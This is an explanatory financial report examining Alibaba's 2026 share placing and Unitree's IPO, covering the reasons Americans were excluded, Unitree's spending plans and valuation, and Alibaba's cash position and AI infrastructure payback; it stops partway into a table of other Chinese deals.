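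Alibaba's $10.2 billion sale would also have been very large for Shanghai. CXMT's IPO, the second-largest ever on the mainland according to Chan, raised $8.6 billion. All 11 STAR Market IPOs in the first half of 2026 together raised 19.6 billion yuan, less than a third of what Alibaba wanted to raise.

Alibaba also had to do little with Beijing before selling shares in Hong Kong. It said it would send the CSRC a report on the placing. Under CSRC rules, a company that sells more shares in a market where it is already listed must report the sale within three working days after it is complete. A company holding its first overseas IPO must file before it lists.

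New companies can't easily copy Alibaba's structure because Beijing has been discouraging mainland businesses from going public in Hong Kong through offshore holding companies. StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer, decided to unwind its offshore structure to preserve its chances of a Hong Kong IPO, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

New York is harder to rule out, because Alibaba's ADSs trade there and a large, established company can often register new shares with the US regulator very quickly. Alibaba could also have included big American institutions in a Hong Kong sale, using a widely used exemption in US law for private sales to them. So it seems to have left Americans out deliberately.

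### Did US investment rules keep Americans out?

US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI are a plausible reason. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. It also requires them to report certain investments in companies whose models were trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. Alibaba's Qwen models easily exceed the lower threshold, and the largest may exceed the higher one.

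The rule generally exempts shares that trade on an exchange, which is why Americans can still buy Alibaba's ADSs. The exemption applies less clearly to new shares bought directly from the company. They are identical to the existing ones, but the money goes to Alibaba, and the rule is meant to keep American money from helping China develop sensitive technology. Alibaba was also raising this money entirely for AI. Its lawyers may well have decided that American buyers weren't worth the risk when there was enough demand elsewhere.

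But the restriction in the placing doesn't match the Treasury rule very well. The rule covers American citizens wherever they live, including those in Hong Kong whom Regulation S generally treats as foreigners. If Alibaba mainly wanted to comply with the Treasury rule, it would have needed further checks on buyers, which its announcement doesn't mention.

Investors often pull back further than such rules require. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that many international firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations before the restrictions took effect. Dollar funds' share of the money raised for Chinese venture capital fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. Both the American rules and China's own crackdown on technology companies contributed to that fall.

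The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is a weaker explanation. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version of the list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. Being on the list mainly prevents a company from doing business with the Pentagon. Americans can still own a listed company's shares, so the list didn't legally prevent Alibaba from selling to American funds, though it could have made some of them nervous.

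Convenience may also have been a reason. By selling only to investors outside the United States, Alibaba avoided preparing documents for American investors and reduced the risk that those investors would sue over the documents. It still received more orders than it needed.

### The queue in Hong Kong

Alibaba's placing bypassed Hong Kong's long queue of IPO candidates. Public applications grew from 292 at the end of 2025 to 443 on June 26, and confidential ones took the total above 500, according to KPMG. At least 46 of the companies waiting in June were related to robotics, according to Free Malaysia Today. They included Leju Robotics, which makes humanoids, and Deep Robotics, which makes four-legged robots like Unitree's.

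DealStreetAsia reported just over 340 public applications by August 19, the day of Unitree's debut. IPOs alone can't explain a fall of about 100 in eight weeks, since only about 25 companies would have listed at the first-half pace. The two counts may use different methods. Hong Kong applications also lapse after six months unless the company renews them, so some companies may have dropped out temporarily.

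DealStreetAsia calculates that the backlog of 340 companies would take well over three years to clear at the first-half pace of 87 listings. This seems to treat 87 as a full-year figure. At 87 listings every six months, the backlog would take about two years to clear.

The wait varies a lot between companies. In January the SFC warned that a senior banker supervising six or more active IPOs would be "strained", which in effect limits each banker to five. Banks have responded by putting large AI companies first. Gordon Crosbie-Walsh of the investment bank ARC Group told DealStreetAsia that smaller or less prepared companies could face delays well into the second half of 2027. Unitree would probably have been near the front of this queue too, because it is famous and profitable.

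At its first-half pace, Hong Kong would have listed about 50 more companies between August 19 and early December. Most of the 340 applicants would still have been waiting or have let their applications lapse. Companies were also applying much faster than they were listing, with 238 applications in the second quarter alone.

A long queue to list can form because companies are confident of finding buyers or because their existing investors want to sell. An AI venture capitalist told DealStreetAsia that some candidates were older technology businesses using an "AI rebranding" to let their backers sell, and doubted that foreign investors had enough money for all the candidates. Robot makers had a particular reason to hurry, because the first few to list could use up much of the money investors wanted to put into the industry.

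## What will Unitree do with the money, and does its business support the price?

Unitree plans to spend 4.2 billion yuan on four projects, with nearly half going to AI models for its robots. It raised about 1.7 billion yuan more than that after costs. Its sales are growing quickly and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) is near 60%, but its profit before one-off items fell in 2026 because it spent much more on research and marketing. The business could plausibly justify the offer price within a few years, but it would justify the first-day closing price only if nearly everything went right.

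### The four projects

| Project | Billion yuan | Part of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models for robots | 2.02 | 48% |
| Robot bodies | 1.11 | 26% |
| New robot products | 0.45 | 11% |
| Factory | 0.62 | 15% |
| Total | 4.20 | 100% |

Robot makers often divide a robot into a body, a "cerebellum" and a "brain". The cerebellum is software that controls balance and movement. The brain is an AI model that interprets instructions and camera images and chooses what the robot does. A robot with a good cerebellum and a poor brain can do a backflip but can't clear an unfamiliar table.

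In a May draft of its prospectus, Unitree admits that it long concentrated on its robots' bodies and movement, and only began to put more money into the AI that serves as their brain in 2024. It has since released two models that anyone can download. One, from September 2025, predicts how the robot's surroundings will change when it acts. The other, from January 2026, turns camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements, and completed 12 handling tasks in tests. Unitree was trying out its models in its own factory but had not yet built them into its products on a large scale.

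Unitree plans to spend 14 times as much on its AI model project as the 145 million yuan it spent on all research and development in 2025. Only 15 million of that year's spending went on cloud computing. The new money is meant to pay for computing power, data from real and simulated robots, and a platform for training and testing models. Some of it will also go into a research centre, so the comparison with yearly research costs isn't exact. Unitree may find it harder to hire good people than to pay them, as it had only 184 research staff at the end of 2025.

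The case for the factory is weaker. Unitree rents all its premises and argues that it can't make robots fast enough to meet demand. But its inventory rose from 368 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.02 billion at the end of September, according to 千龙网's *宇树上市后首份财报！净利润增长271%* (2026). Unitree may have been stocking up for the usually busy fourth quarter, but a company short of capacity would have trouble building up so much stock.

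### What happens to the surplus?

The surplus is 1.72 billion yuan. The draft prospectus addresses only a shortfall, which Unitree would cover itself.

Under CSRC rules in force since June 2025, a company must spend any surplus on existing or new projects, or on buying back and cancelling its own shares. It can't use the surplus to repay bank loans or add it permanently to its working capital, but it can keep the money in safe investments until it is needed.

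Unitree had 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, so most of the IPO money was evidently still unspent. At the end of 2025, before the IPO, it had no bank loans and about 2.6 billion yuan in cash and financial investments, enough to pay for more than half of the plan.

On October 28, Unitree and its shareholder HongShan, a venture capital firm, announced a programme to invest in young robotics companies. Unitree will probably have to use other money for this, because the rules require a company to spend IPO proceeds on its main business.

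### What does DeepSeek bring?

DeepSeek's part in the IPO suggests that it could help Unitree with its robots' brain. The allotment list in the China Securities Journal puts DeepSeek in a category for large companies that have a strategic partnership with the issuer or aim to work with it over the long term. Companies in this category normally sign a cooperation agreement with the issuer, but such agreements can be little more than statements of intent.

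The two companies have something to offer each other. DeepSeek can train large models cheaply, while Unitree has robots and the data they collect. Unitree has already put language models into its G1 humanoid, and a better one could help a robot interpret instructions and plan a task. But a language model isn't enough to control how hard a robot grips a cup. Unitree needs data from robots handling objects for that, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have it.

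There is little evidence that Unitree and DeepSeek worked together before the IPO. The draft prospectus's section on research partnerships from 2023 to 2025 describes only one, a five-year agreement with a Chinese university. DeepSeek agreed to a three-year lock-up, but it owns only 0.23% of Unitree, and neither company depends on the partnership.

### Who buys the robots?

Universities, laboratories and technology companies buy most of Unitree's robots for research, testing their own software on them. Other robot makers also buy from Unitree. Galbot, a Beijing company that develops AI for robots, bought 18 million yuan of Unitree's products in 2025, partly for its own research and partly to modify and resell.

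Industrial companies have mostly been testing the robots. Unitree says those that have tried them include two state power grid operators, the oil group CNPC, Amazon and the chemical company BASF. CNPC and one of the grid operators are also strategic investors in Unitree.

Unitree does not depend heavily on any one customer. Its five largest brought in 12% of revenue in 2025, and the largest, an unnamed European company, only 3%. Distributors handled 38% of sales, so it is hard to tell from the accounts how many robots go to laboratories and how many to shops, schools or stage shows.

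| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robots sold | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price | 32,300 yuan | 30,300 yuan |
| Gross margin | 52% | 57% |
| Humanoids sold | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price | 260,400 yuan | 166,400 yuan |
| Gross margin | 69% | 63% |

Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025, but it counts a robot as sold only once the customer has accepted it. Humanoids brought in 52% of revenue from its main business and four-legged robots 42%. Most of the rest came from parts.

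The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 36% in a year, partly because it sold more of the G1, which is smaller than its first humanoid, and partly because it cut prices as competition grew. Its overall gross margin still rose from 57% to 60%, while four rivals listed in the prospectus had margins between 38% and 53%. Unitree keeps its costs down by making its own main parts and using many of them in both kinds of robot.

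### Revenue is up and profit is down

Unitree's revenue was 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 48.5% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Combining this with the draft prospectus and the third-quarter results gives the figures for each quarter. Profit figures exclude non-recurring items.

| 2026 | Revenue | Change from 2025 | Profit | Change from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
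| First quarter | 423 million yuan | +68% | 40 million yuan | −53% |
| Second quarter | 729 million yuan | +39% | 204 million yuan | −6% |
| Third quarter | 665 million yuan | +70% | 105 million yuan | −17% |
| Nine months | 1,817 million yuan | +56% | 349 million yuan | −19% |

The third quarter's 70% growth is measured against a weak quarter in 2025, which makes it look like a sharp acceleration. Revenue was 9% lower than in the second quarter.

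Some headlines reported that profit rose 271% in the first nine months. That figure includes non-recurring items, and Unitree attributes the increase partly to a one-off, non-cash cost of 349 million yuan in 2025, for shares it had issued cheaply to a vehicle that holds shares for its staff. The same cost explains most of the gap between the price-to-earnings ratios of 219 and 103 at the offer price.

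Costs of this kind still matter. Unitree plans to give staff at least half of Wang's interest in the vehicle within the two calendar years after the third anniversary of its listing, and warns that this could reduce its profit considerably. The higher the share price at the time, the larger the cost would be.

Profit before one-off items fell because Unitree spent more on research and selling. In the first nine months, research costs rose by 173 million yuan and selling costs by 154 million, partly because Unitree paid for publicity around the Spring Festival Gala. Profit fell by only 81 million yuan, so it would have grown if Unitree had held these costs steady. In the third quarter, research took 19% of revenue, up from 9% a year earlier. Yicai's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) attributes the increase in research costs mainly to AI models, computing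 power, new staff and new products.

Research spending will probably hold down Unitree's profit for years, because a company has to count most of it as a cost right away, even if investors supplied the money. The three research projects total 3.58 billion yuan, or 716 million a year if Unitree spends it evenly over five years. That is more than its entire 2025 profit of 591 million yuan before one-off items. Part of the money will go into buildings and equipment, though, and Unitree will record that cost over a longer period.

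### What profit would justify the price?

A price-to-earnings ratio of 40 is close to the average for Unitree's official industry. The company's value divided by 40 is the profit that would give this ratio.

| | At the offer price | At the first-day close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of Unitree | 61 billion yuan | 341.8 billion yuan |
| Yearly profit needed | 1.53 billion yuan | 8.55 billion yuan |
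| Compared with 2025 profit before one-off items | 2.6 times | 14.5 times |
| Revenue needed at the 2025 profit margin of 35% | 4.4 billion yuan | 24.6 billion yuan |
| Revenue needed at the 2026 profit margin of 19% | 7.9 billion yuan | 44.5 billion yuan |

If profit grew by 50% a year from its 2025 level, Unitree would reach the first target in a little over two years and the second in six to seven. Profit is currently falling, so this growth has not begun. An investor who bought at 845 yuan would have earned nothing by either point if the share price had stayed the same.

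The prospectus quotes a forecast from the Chinese research firm GGII that the world will buy about 606,000 humanoids in 2030, for $15 billion (about 100 billion yuan). Unitree had 32% of humanoid shipments in 2025. If it took the same share of spending in 2030 and kept its 2025 profit margin, it would earn about 11 billion yuan from humanoids alone, more than enough to justify the first-day closing price.

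Less generous assumptions give a much lower value. With 20% of the market and the 2026 margin, Unitree would earn 3.9 billion yuan from humanoids. At 40 times those earnings, the company would be worth about 155 billion yuan, or 384 yuan a share. That is less than half the first-day close but two and a half times the offer price. Both calculations leave out four-legged robots and rely on a forecast for a market that barely existed in 2023, when Unitree sold five humanoids.

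Private investors had valued Unitree at only 12.7 billion yuan when they bought new shares in June 2025. The IPO price 14 months later was almost five times what they had paid per share, and the first-day close was 27 times. Unitree grew a lot in the meantime, but by far less than 27-fold.

### Does Unitree's head start matter?

Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, rated the shares a "buy" on their first day of trading. It argued that developing new products quickly gave Unitree a "first-mover advantage", according to Gordon. The company's record up to 2025 is good evidence for this. Unitree released its second humanoid only nine months after its first, and it sold thousands while most rivals were selling hundreds or fewer. Researchers who have written software for a Unitree robot also have a reason to buy another one.

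But the lead was already shrinking when Nomura published its rating. AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026, according to two research firms cited by Yicai. Robot makers worldwide shipped about 19,100 humanoids in those six months, Xinhua reports. The total for all of 2025 was about 17,000, based on Unitree's shipments and market share that year. So the market at least doubled in a year, while Unitree's revenue grew by less than 50%. Falling prices and slower sales of four-legged robots could explain part of the gap, but Unitree probably lost market share as well.

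Wang had aimed to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids in 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Even if Unitree had kept its 32% share in the first half, it would have shipped about 6,200, on course for the lower end of that range.

### Will people keep buying robots?

HSBC's analysts wrote in mid-July that the surge in robot shipments across the market "could be illusionary" and was unlikely to last another one to two years unless the robots' AI improved significantly.

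This is the most serious argument against the share price, because a laboratory that buys ten humanoids to work on the brain problem has little reason to buy a hundred if it makes no progress. A factory that had found a useful job for them would keep ordering. Sales to other robot companies also depend on those companies continuing to raise money. Unitree concedes much of this in its prospectus, where it writes that human workers and ordinary industrial machines are better value in many factories, that most consumers have no pressing need for a robot, and that weaker demand for rented robots could push prices down.

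Unitree's 70% revenue growth in the third quarter shows that demand had not collapsed by September, but HSBC could still be right, because its forecast runs until mid-2027 or mid-2028. The unsold stock fits HSBC's view slightly better than Nomura's. Unitree seems to agree with HSBC that better AI models are needed, since it is putting more money and people into them than into anything else. If the models improve enough, they will meet HSBC's condition for the boom to continue. However, a rival or an AI company might develop good enough models first, and Unitree would then be selling robots that run on another company's models. That could still be a good business, but probably not one with 60% margins.

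### The American ban

In late July, weeks before the IPO, the United States banned foreign-made robots on national security grounds. The Pentagon has also put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, wrote on August 18 that losing access to the US could noticeably slow Unitree's revenue growth and deprive it of useful feedback from American customers.

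The US accounted for 18% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, or about 306 million yuan. Unitree added more than twice that in new revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it can keep growing without American customers. Losing them would have a greater effect on profit. At a gross margin of 60%, US sales in 2025 contributed about 184 million yuan towards research, marketing and profit. Unitree couldn't easily cut its research costs if Americans stopped buying, so losing all of these sales could have reduced its 2025 profit before one-off items by up to 31%.

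The ban exempts models already sold in the US, which should limit the damage at first. But the exemption will matter less with each new robot Unitree releases, and Nomura praised its frequent releases as a strength. Researchers in particular will not want to be limited to old models for long.

Total revenue grew strongly in the quarter after the ban, but it is a poor measure of American sales. Unitree's sales in China had been growing much faster than its sales abroad since early 2025, and that growth could easily have offset a fall in the US. American buyers may also have ordered exempt models early in case the rules became stricter, in which case the damage would appear only in later quarters.

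## Why did Alibaba issue new shares, and will its AI spending pay back?

Alibaba had nearly seven times as much cash as the HK$80 billion it raised in August, so it did not need the money to pay its bills. But it had large debts, and it was spending far more on AI than its businesses brought in. It expects this to continue until mid-2028, and by then it could have used up all the cash it holds beyond its debts. Its managers say AI computing equipment pays for itself within three years. That is plausible while computing power is scarce, but it would take much longer if prices fell or machines sat idle.

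### How much cash did Alibaba really have?

Alibaba held 474.5 billion yuan ($69.9 billion) of cash and liquid investments on June 30, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), published three days before the placing. The placing raised about 69 billion yuan after costs, at the exchange rate in the announcement.

The 474.5 billion overstates what Alibaba could comfortably spend, because it also owed 266.5 billion.

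| June 30, 2026 | Billion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| Cash and liquid investments | 474.5 |
| Bank loans | −86.6 |
| Ordinary bonds | −115.7 |
| Convertible and exchangeable bonds | −64.2 |
| Net cash | 208.0 |

This matches the $30.7 billion of net cash that chief financial officer Toby Xu reported on the results call, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Some of the debt isn't due for more than five years, and excluding it, Xu put net cash at 46.5 billion. The transcript gives that figure in yuan, but it must be in dollars, since excluding debt can't reduce net cash.

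Alibaba was using up its cash quickly. In the June quarter, its operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan, while its capital expenditure was 67.7 billion, up 75% from a year earlier. Its free cash outflow was 44.7 billion yuan, up from 18.8 billion a year earlier. At that rate, its net cash would have lasted less than five quarters.

In November, chief executive Eddie Wu said he expected investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The cash outflow in the September quarter was 34.5 billion yuan. If it stays at that level for the seven quarters to June 2028, Alibaba will use another 241 billion yuan.

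June's net cash plus the placing, minus the September outflow, comes to about 243 billion yuan. Alibaba would therefore reach mid-2028 with almost no net cash. Without the placing, it would owe about 67 billion yuan more than it held. This estimate excludes dividends, share buybacks and sales of investments, and the outflow could well be larger in the years of heaviest spending.

Alibaba was large enough to carry some net debt. It also had other assets to sell, including about 250 billion yuan of securities outside its liquid investments and 203 billion yuan of stakes in companies such as the payments group Ant. But large stakes can take a long time to sell, and a company that waits until it needs money may have to accept a low price. The placing looks more like preparation for the next two years than a response to a shortage in August.

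### Why did profit fall by 75%?

Alibaba's net profit fell from 42.4 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 10.4 billion a year later, and its accounts are detailed enough to break down the decline.

| Cause | Effect on the fall, billion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| Bigger loss on AI models and apps | 10.6 |
| Write-down of past acquisitions, European fine and similar items | 8.7 |
| Smaller gains on investments | 8.4 |
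| Health, media, maps, games and other technology businesses | 4.0 |
| Higher taxes | 3.9 |
| Higher profit from cloud computing | −3.2 |
| Other items | −0.5 |
| Total | 31.9 |

The European Commission imposed the €550 million fine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The fine accounts for only about an eighth of the fall.

Spending on data centres and chips explains less of the fall in Alibaba's profit than the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) suggests. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation, instead of deducting the whole price from its profit when it buys one. Alibaba's depreciation rose from 6.9 billion yuan to 11.8 billion, an increase equal to 15% of the fall in profit. The loss on AI models and apps grew much more,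 which Alibaba attributes to greater investment in AI and the cost of running its Qwen app.

Most of the cost of the new equipment has yet to be deducted from Alibaba's profits. If all 67.7 billion yuan of June-quarter spending went on servers that last five years, depreciation would add about 3.4 billion yuan to costs each quarter over that period.

Alibaba was short of free cash flow because of its spending on equipment, even though its cash from operations rose by 11%. The drop in profit is a poor explanation for the share sale, because writing down an old acquisition uses no cash, and nor does a smaller rise in the value of an investment.

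### Cash, bonds, convertibles or shares?

Alibaba could have paid for another 69 billion yuan of equipment in four main ways.

| Source | Cost to existing shareholders | Repayment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own cash | Lost interest on deposits | None |
| Ordinary bonds | About 2.5 billion yuan of interest a year | In full |
| Convertible bonds | Little or no interest, but dilution if the share price rises enough | In full, unless holders take shares |
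| New shares | 3.57% of all future profits | None |

The interest figure is based on an assumed rate of 3.6% a year on new debt, the average Alibaba paid on its existing debt in the June quarter. That average includes some convertible bonds that pay no interest, so an ordinary bond might cost more.

The cost of the new shares depends on how well Alibaba does. Excluding investment gains, write-downs and a few other items, Alibaba earned 20.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, an annual rate of 83 billion. The new shareholders' portion would be about 3 billion yuan a year, slightly more than the 2.5 billion in annual interest on a bond. If profit doubles, their portion doubles too, while the interest stays the same. If the AI investment fails, the shares will have been the cheaper choice, because Alibaba never has to buy them back.

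A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. In September 2025, Alibaba issued $3.17 billion of convertibles that pay no interest and fall due in 2032. For each $1,000 of bonds, a holder can take either $1,000 in 2032 or 5.1773 ADSs, which are worth more than $1,000 only if the ADS price is above $193.15. At the last ADS price before the placing, they were worth only $618, so holders had no reason to convert.

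These were good terms for Alibaba's shareholders. If the ADS price reaches $250, each $1,000 bond will convert into $1,294 of shares, costing shareholders $294 more than repaying the loan. But Alibaba will have had years of interest-free money, and its share price will be much higher. The placing price was equivalent to $115 an ADS, so Alibaba created 68% more shares for each dollar raised than it would through the convertible.

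Alibaba probably couldn't have repeated those terms in August 2026. With the ADSs at $119, buyers would have wanted a lower conversion price. Convertibles are also awkward for a company making a risky investment, because if the investment fails and the share price stays low, holders ask for cash when the company has less of it.

At the end of March 2026, Alibaba still had not spent $518 million of the money it had raised more than six months earlier, in 2025. This makes it even less likely that the company urgently needed cash.

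Timing may also have mattered. Alibaba spent $162 million buying back its own shares in the June quarter, at an average of about $97 an ADS. Two months later it sold new shares at the equivalent of $115 an ADS, and the higher price meant less dilution. The buyback was too small compared with the placing to suggest a clever trade.

### What did Alibaba promise to do with the money?

Alibaba has promised to spend 100% of the net proceeds on full-stack AI, including expanding and improving its AI infrastructure. The placing announcement does not break the spending down between chips, data centres and models, or give a timetable. Unitree, which raised a tenth as much, had to describe four projects and give a figure for each.

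The promise hardly restricts Alibaba. The proceeds equal 1.02 times its capital expenditure in the June quarter, so it could spend them all on AI infrastructure in little more than three months without changing its plans. Each yuan of the proceeds spent on a data centre also frees a yuan of Alibaba's own cash for something else.

### The 380 billion yuan plan

In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. 饶 notes that this is more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, according to StatementDog's summary of the call. The placing would pay for 36% of the remaining 190 billion yuan.

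That half won't last until February 2028 if spending stays near its current pace. At the June quarter's rate, it would be gone in less than nine months. Wu said spending would not be that high every quarter, because it partly reflected when hardware arrived, Yicai Global reported in August. But even at the September quarter's 50.5 billion yuan, the remaining money would run out around mid-2027.

Alibaba will probably spend more than 380 billion yuan. Its managers had already suggested in November 2025 that the figure might be "on the low side", according to MarketBeat's (2025) summary of that month's call.

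Higher spending doesn't always buy more computing power. Alibaba attributes the June increase partly to rising prices for many chip components, and also to the timing of purchases and greater demand for ordinary processors, which AI agents use heavily. It gave similar reasons for the September quarter, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

### Does AI computing pay for itself in three years?

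Wu told analysts on August 20 that Alibaba expected its investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. Better margins on AI products could bring that closer to two and a half years, Yicai Global reported. Xu said that servers with their chips typically break even within three years and have a useful life of five, which leaves at least two years of positive cash flow.

Xu's version covers only the servers. A data centre also needs a building, a power supply and cooling, and Alibaba has to train its models before it can sell access to them. Including those costs would slow the payback, though a building can outlast several generations of chips.

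Suppose a batch of servers costs 120 million yuan and would earn 80 million a year if customers rented them all the time. Customers rent them 80% of the time, so they earn 64 million. Electricity, staff and repairs cost 24 million a year whether or not the servers are busy. That leaves 40 million a year, so the servers pay for themselves in three years. Over five years they earn 200 million after running costs, which is 80 million more than their purchase price.

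| Case | Payback | Gain or loss over the servers' life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | 3.0 years | +80 million yuan |
| Rental prices 12.5% higher | 2.5 years | +120 million |
| Customers rent 60% of the time | 5.0 years | 0 |
| Rental prices fall by 10% each year | 3.8 years | +22 million |
| Rental prices fall by 20% each year | Never | −25 million |
| Servers last three years | 3.0 years | 0 |
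| Building and power supply cost another 30 million | 3.8 years | +50 million |

Higher prices raise the margin (here, the share of revenue left after running costs) from 62.5% to 66.7%, which is enough to shorten the payback period from three years to two and a half. Wu's more optimistic figure therefore needs only a small improvement. But a drop in use from 80% to 60% cancels the whole gain, because running costs stay the same.

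How long the chips last determines whether Alibaba makes any profit after the payback period, though it doesn't change the payback time itself. A three-year payback gives an annual return of about 20% if the servers last five years, 13% if they last four, and zero if they last three. Alibaba's own plans give some reason to doubt that they will stay useful for five. Its M890 chip went on sale in large clusters through its cloud in August, and its successor, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Customers may not pay much to use a 2026 chip in 2030, although even old chips are in demand during a shortage.

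StatementDog's summary lists other ways to improve the return, including using more of Alibaba's own chips, building data centres with partners and taking payment from customers in advance. The last two let Alibaba put less of its own money into a server and get it back sooner, but they don't make the server more profitable.

If Alibaba was sure of a 20% annual return, its existing shareholders would have been better off had it borrowed at around 4%, because they wouldn't have had to share the gain with new investors. Selling shares instead suggests that its managers wanted protection in case the investment went wrong. That is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with Wu's description of AI as Alibaba's "most certain growth engine".

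### Do the accounts support the claim?

To recover within three years the 190 billion yuan it had spent by June, Alibaba would need about 63 billion a year after running costs. In the June quarter, outside customers were buying AI-related products at an annual rate of only 49.5 billion, before deducting costs. That rate had reached 72 billion by the September quarter.

This doesn't refute Wu, because much of the equipment was new and had barely started to bring in revenue. Some of it serves ordinary cloud customers or Alibaba's own businesses. AI-related revenue grew by 45% between the two quarters, and a few more quarters of similar growth would make a three-year payback look realistic.

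Alibaba's own use of the equipment is harder to judge. Alibaba says AI products made up 35% of the cloud unit's outside revenue in the June quarter, up from 30% in the March quarter. That implies the unit's outside revenue was about 35 billion yuan, out of total revenue of 48.4 billion, so more than a quarter came from other parts of Alibaba.

When the Qwen app pays Alibaba's cloud unit for computing power, the servers appear to be earning back their cost, but shareholders gain nothing unless Qwen earns that money from outside Alibaba. Adding the cloud unit's profit to the loss on AI models and apps therefore gives a better measure of the return. Their combined loss fell from 8.2 billion yuan in the June quarter to 1.7 billion in the September quarter.

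### The sceptics' case

On the day Alibaba's shares fell, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Alibaba raises $10 billion to keep up in the AI race* that investors around the world worry that technology companies' revenue can't keep up with their AI spending. Yicai Global made the same complaint about Alibaba. Alibaba's main business, e-commerce, isn't growing much either. Its revenue rose by 4% in the June quarter, and all of the increase came from fast deliveries, where Alibaba was still losing money.

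The sceptics' best argument is that heavy spending by Alibaba and its competitors could end the supply shortage, which would lower rental prices. Xu attributed the cloud unit's better margin partly to greater pricing power during the shortage, and the table shows how quickly lower prices could spoil the return. Early buyers may recover their money before prices fall, but the heaviest spending is planned for 2027 and 2028.

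The claim is also new. According to MarketBeat, Alibaba's managers said in November 2025 that the revenue they would get from capital expenditure was hard to quantify. Nine months later they gave a figure, and three days after that Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares. The managers may have learned more from running the machines, but managers whose company is about to sell shares also have an obvious reason to be optimistic.

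### What happened in the September quarter?

Alibaba published its next results on November 19. The figures below come from 饶 and Yicai, and from the June announcement.

| Billion yuan | June quarter | September quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | 269.0 | 271.5 |
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related product revenue | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Loss on AI models and apps | 13.9 | 10.5 |
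| Cash from operations | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash outflow | 44.7 | 34.5 |

Revenue at Alibaba's cloud business was 53% higher than a year earlier, and its profit margin (before interest, tax and a few other items) rose from 11.6% to 14.5% in one quarter.

Net profit for ordinary shareholders tripled from a year earlier to 64.5 billion yuan, but this is a poor measure of the return on Alibaba's AI spending. Interest and investment gains were 73.3 billion yuan, mostly because shares that Alibaba owns in other companies had become more valuable. Without such gains and a few other items, profit was 19.9 billion yuan, below the 26.6 billion that analysts expected.

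Alibaba's operating profit recovered strongly from a weak quarter in 2025. E-commerce profit rose by more than the company's total operating profit, mainly because Alibaba lost less on fast deliveries.

The free cash outflow shrank by 10 billion yuan from the June quarter only because Alibaba bought less equipment. Cash from operations fell, even though cloud customers had paid more in advance. Xu said the company aimed to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible.

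### A smaller plan with a bigger peak

Wu also said on November 19 that Alibaba might lower its target of having data centres with more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, because changes in government policy on computing power were likely to affect construction. Capital expenditure might also fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

This seems to contradict Wu's forecast that investment would peak in 2027 and early 2028. Both statements can be true if Alibaba spends heavily on Chinese chips over the next two years and then builds less than it once planned. The lower target therefore offers little reassurance to investors who hoped spending would fall quickly.

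*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that new US export controls were a major reason for the change, and that Alibaba and its rival Tencent both responded by relying more on Chinese chips. Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing power after 2027 to come from its chip unit, T-Head, and will invest heavily in expanding production, according to Caixin. Wu said domestic computing power was developing "faster than we expected" and would become the main source of the cloud unit's growth, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

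By early August, over 650 outside customers had already used chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, through Alibaba's cloud. These chips are sold under the Zhenwu name. Alibaba described its plans for the HK$80 billion only vaguely, so it can move money from foreign chips to its own without breaking its commitments to investors.

The effect on the payback is hard to predict. Alibaba may save money by designing its own chips instead of paying another company's profit margin, but only if its chips perform well enough for their price. The export controls could also prolong the shortage in China, which would keep the price of renting computing power high but leave Alibaba with less of it to rent out.

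Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, down from 53% in the September quarter. Alibaba still kept its 2030 target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers, with a 20% profit margin. That revenue was running at about $21 billion a year in the June quarter, so it must grow almost fivefold to reach the target. Four years of 30% growth would less than triple it, and four years at 45% would multiply it by 4.4. Alibaba will therefore need growth at or above the top of Wu's range nearly every year.

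## How large were the two deals beside other fundraising in China and the United States?

Alibaba's placing was probably the largest AI-related share sale on a Chinese exchange in 2026, while Unitree's IPO was fairly small. The summer rise in fundraising had begun by July, weeks before FinanceAsia reported it. American companies raised and spent far more. Alphabet, Google's owner, sold nearly $85 billion of shares during the year, more than all the Chinese deals in the table below combined.

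### The other Chinese deals

| 2026 | Company | Where | Type | Billion dollars |
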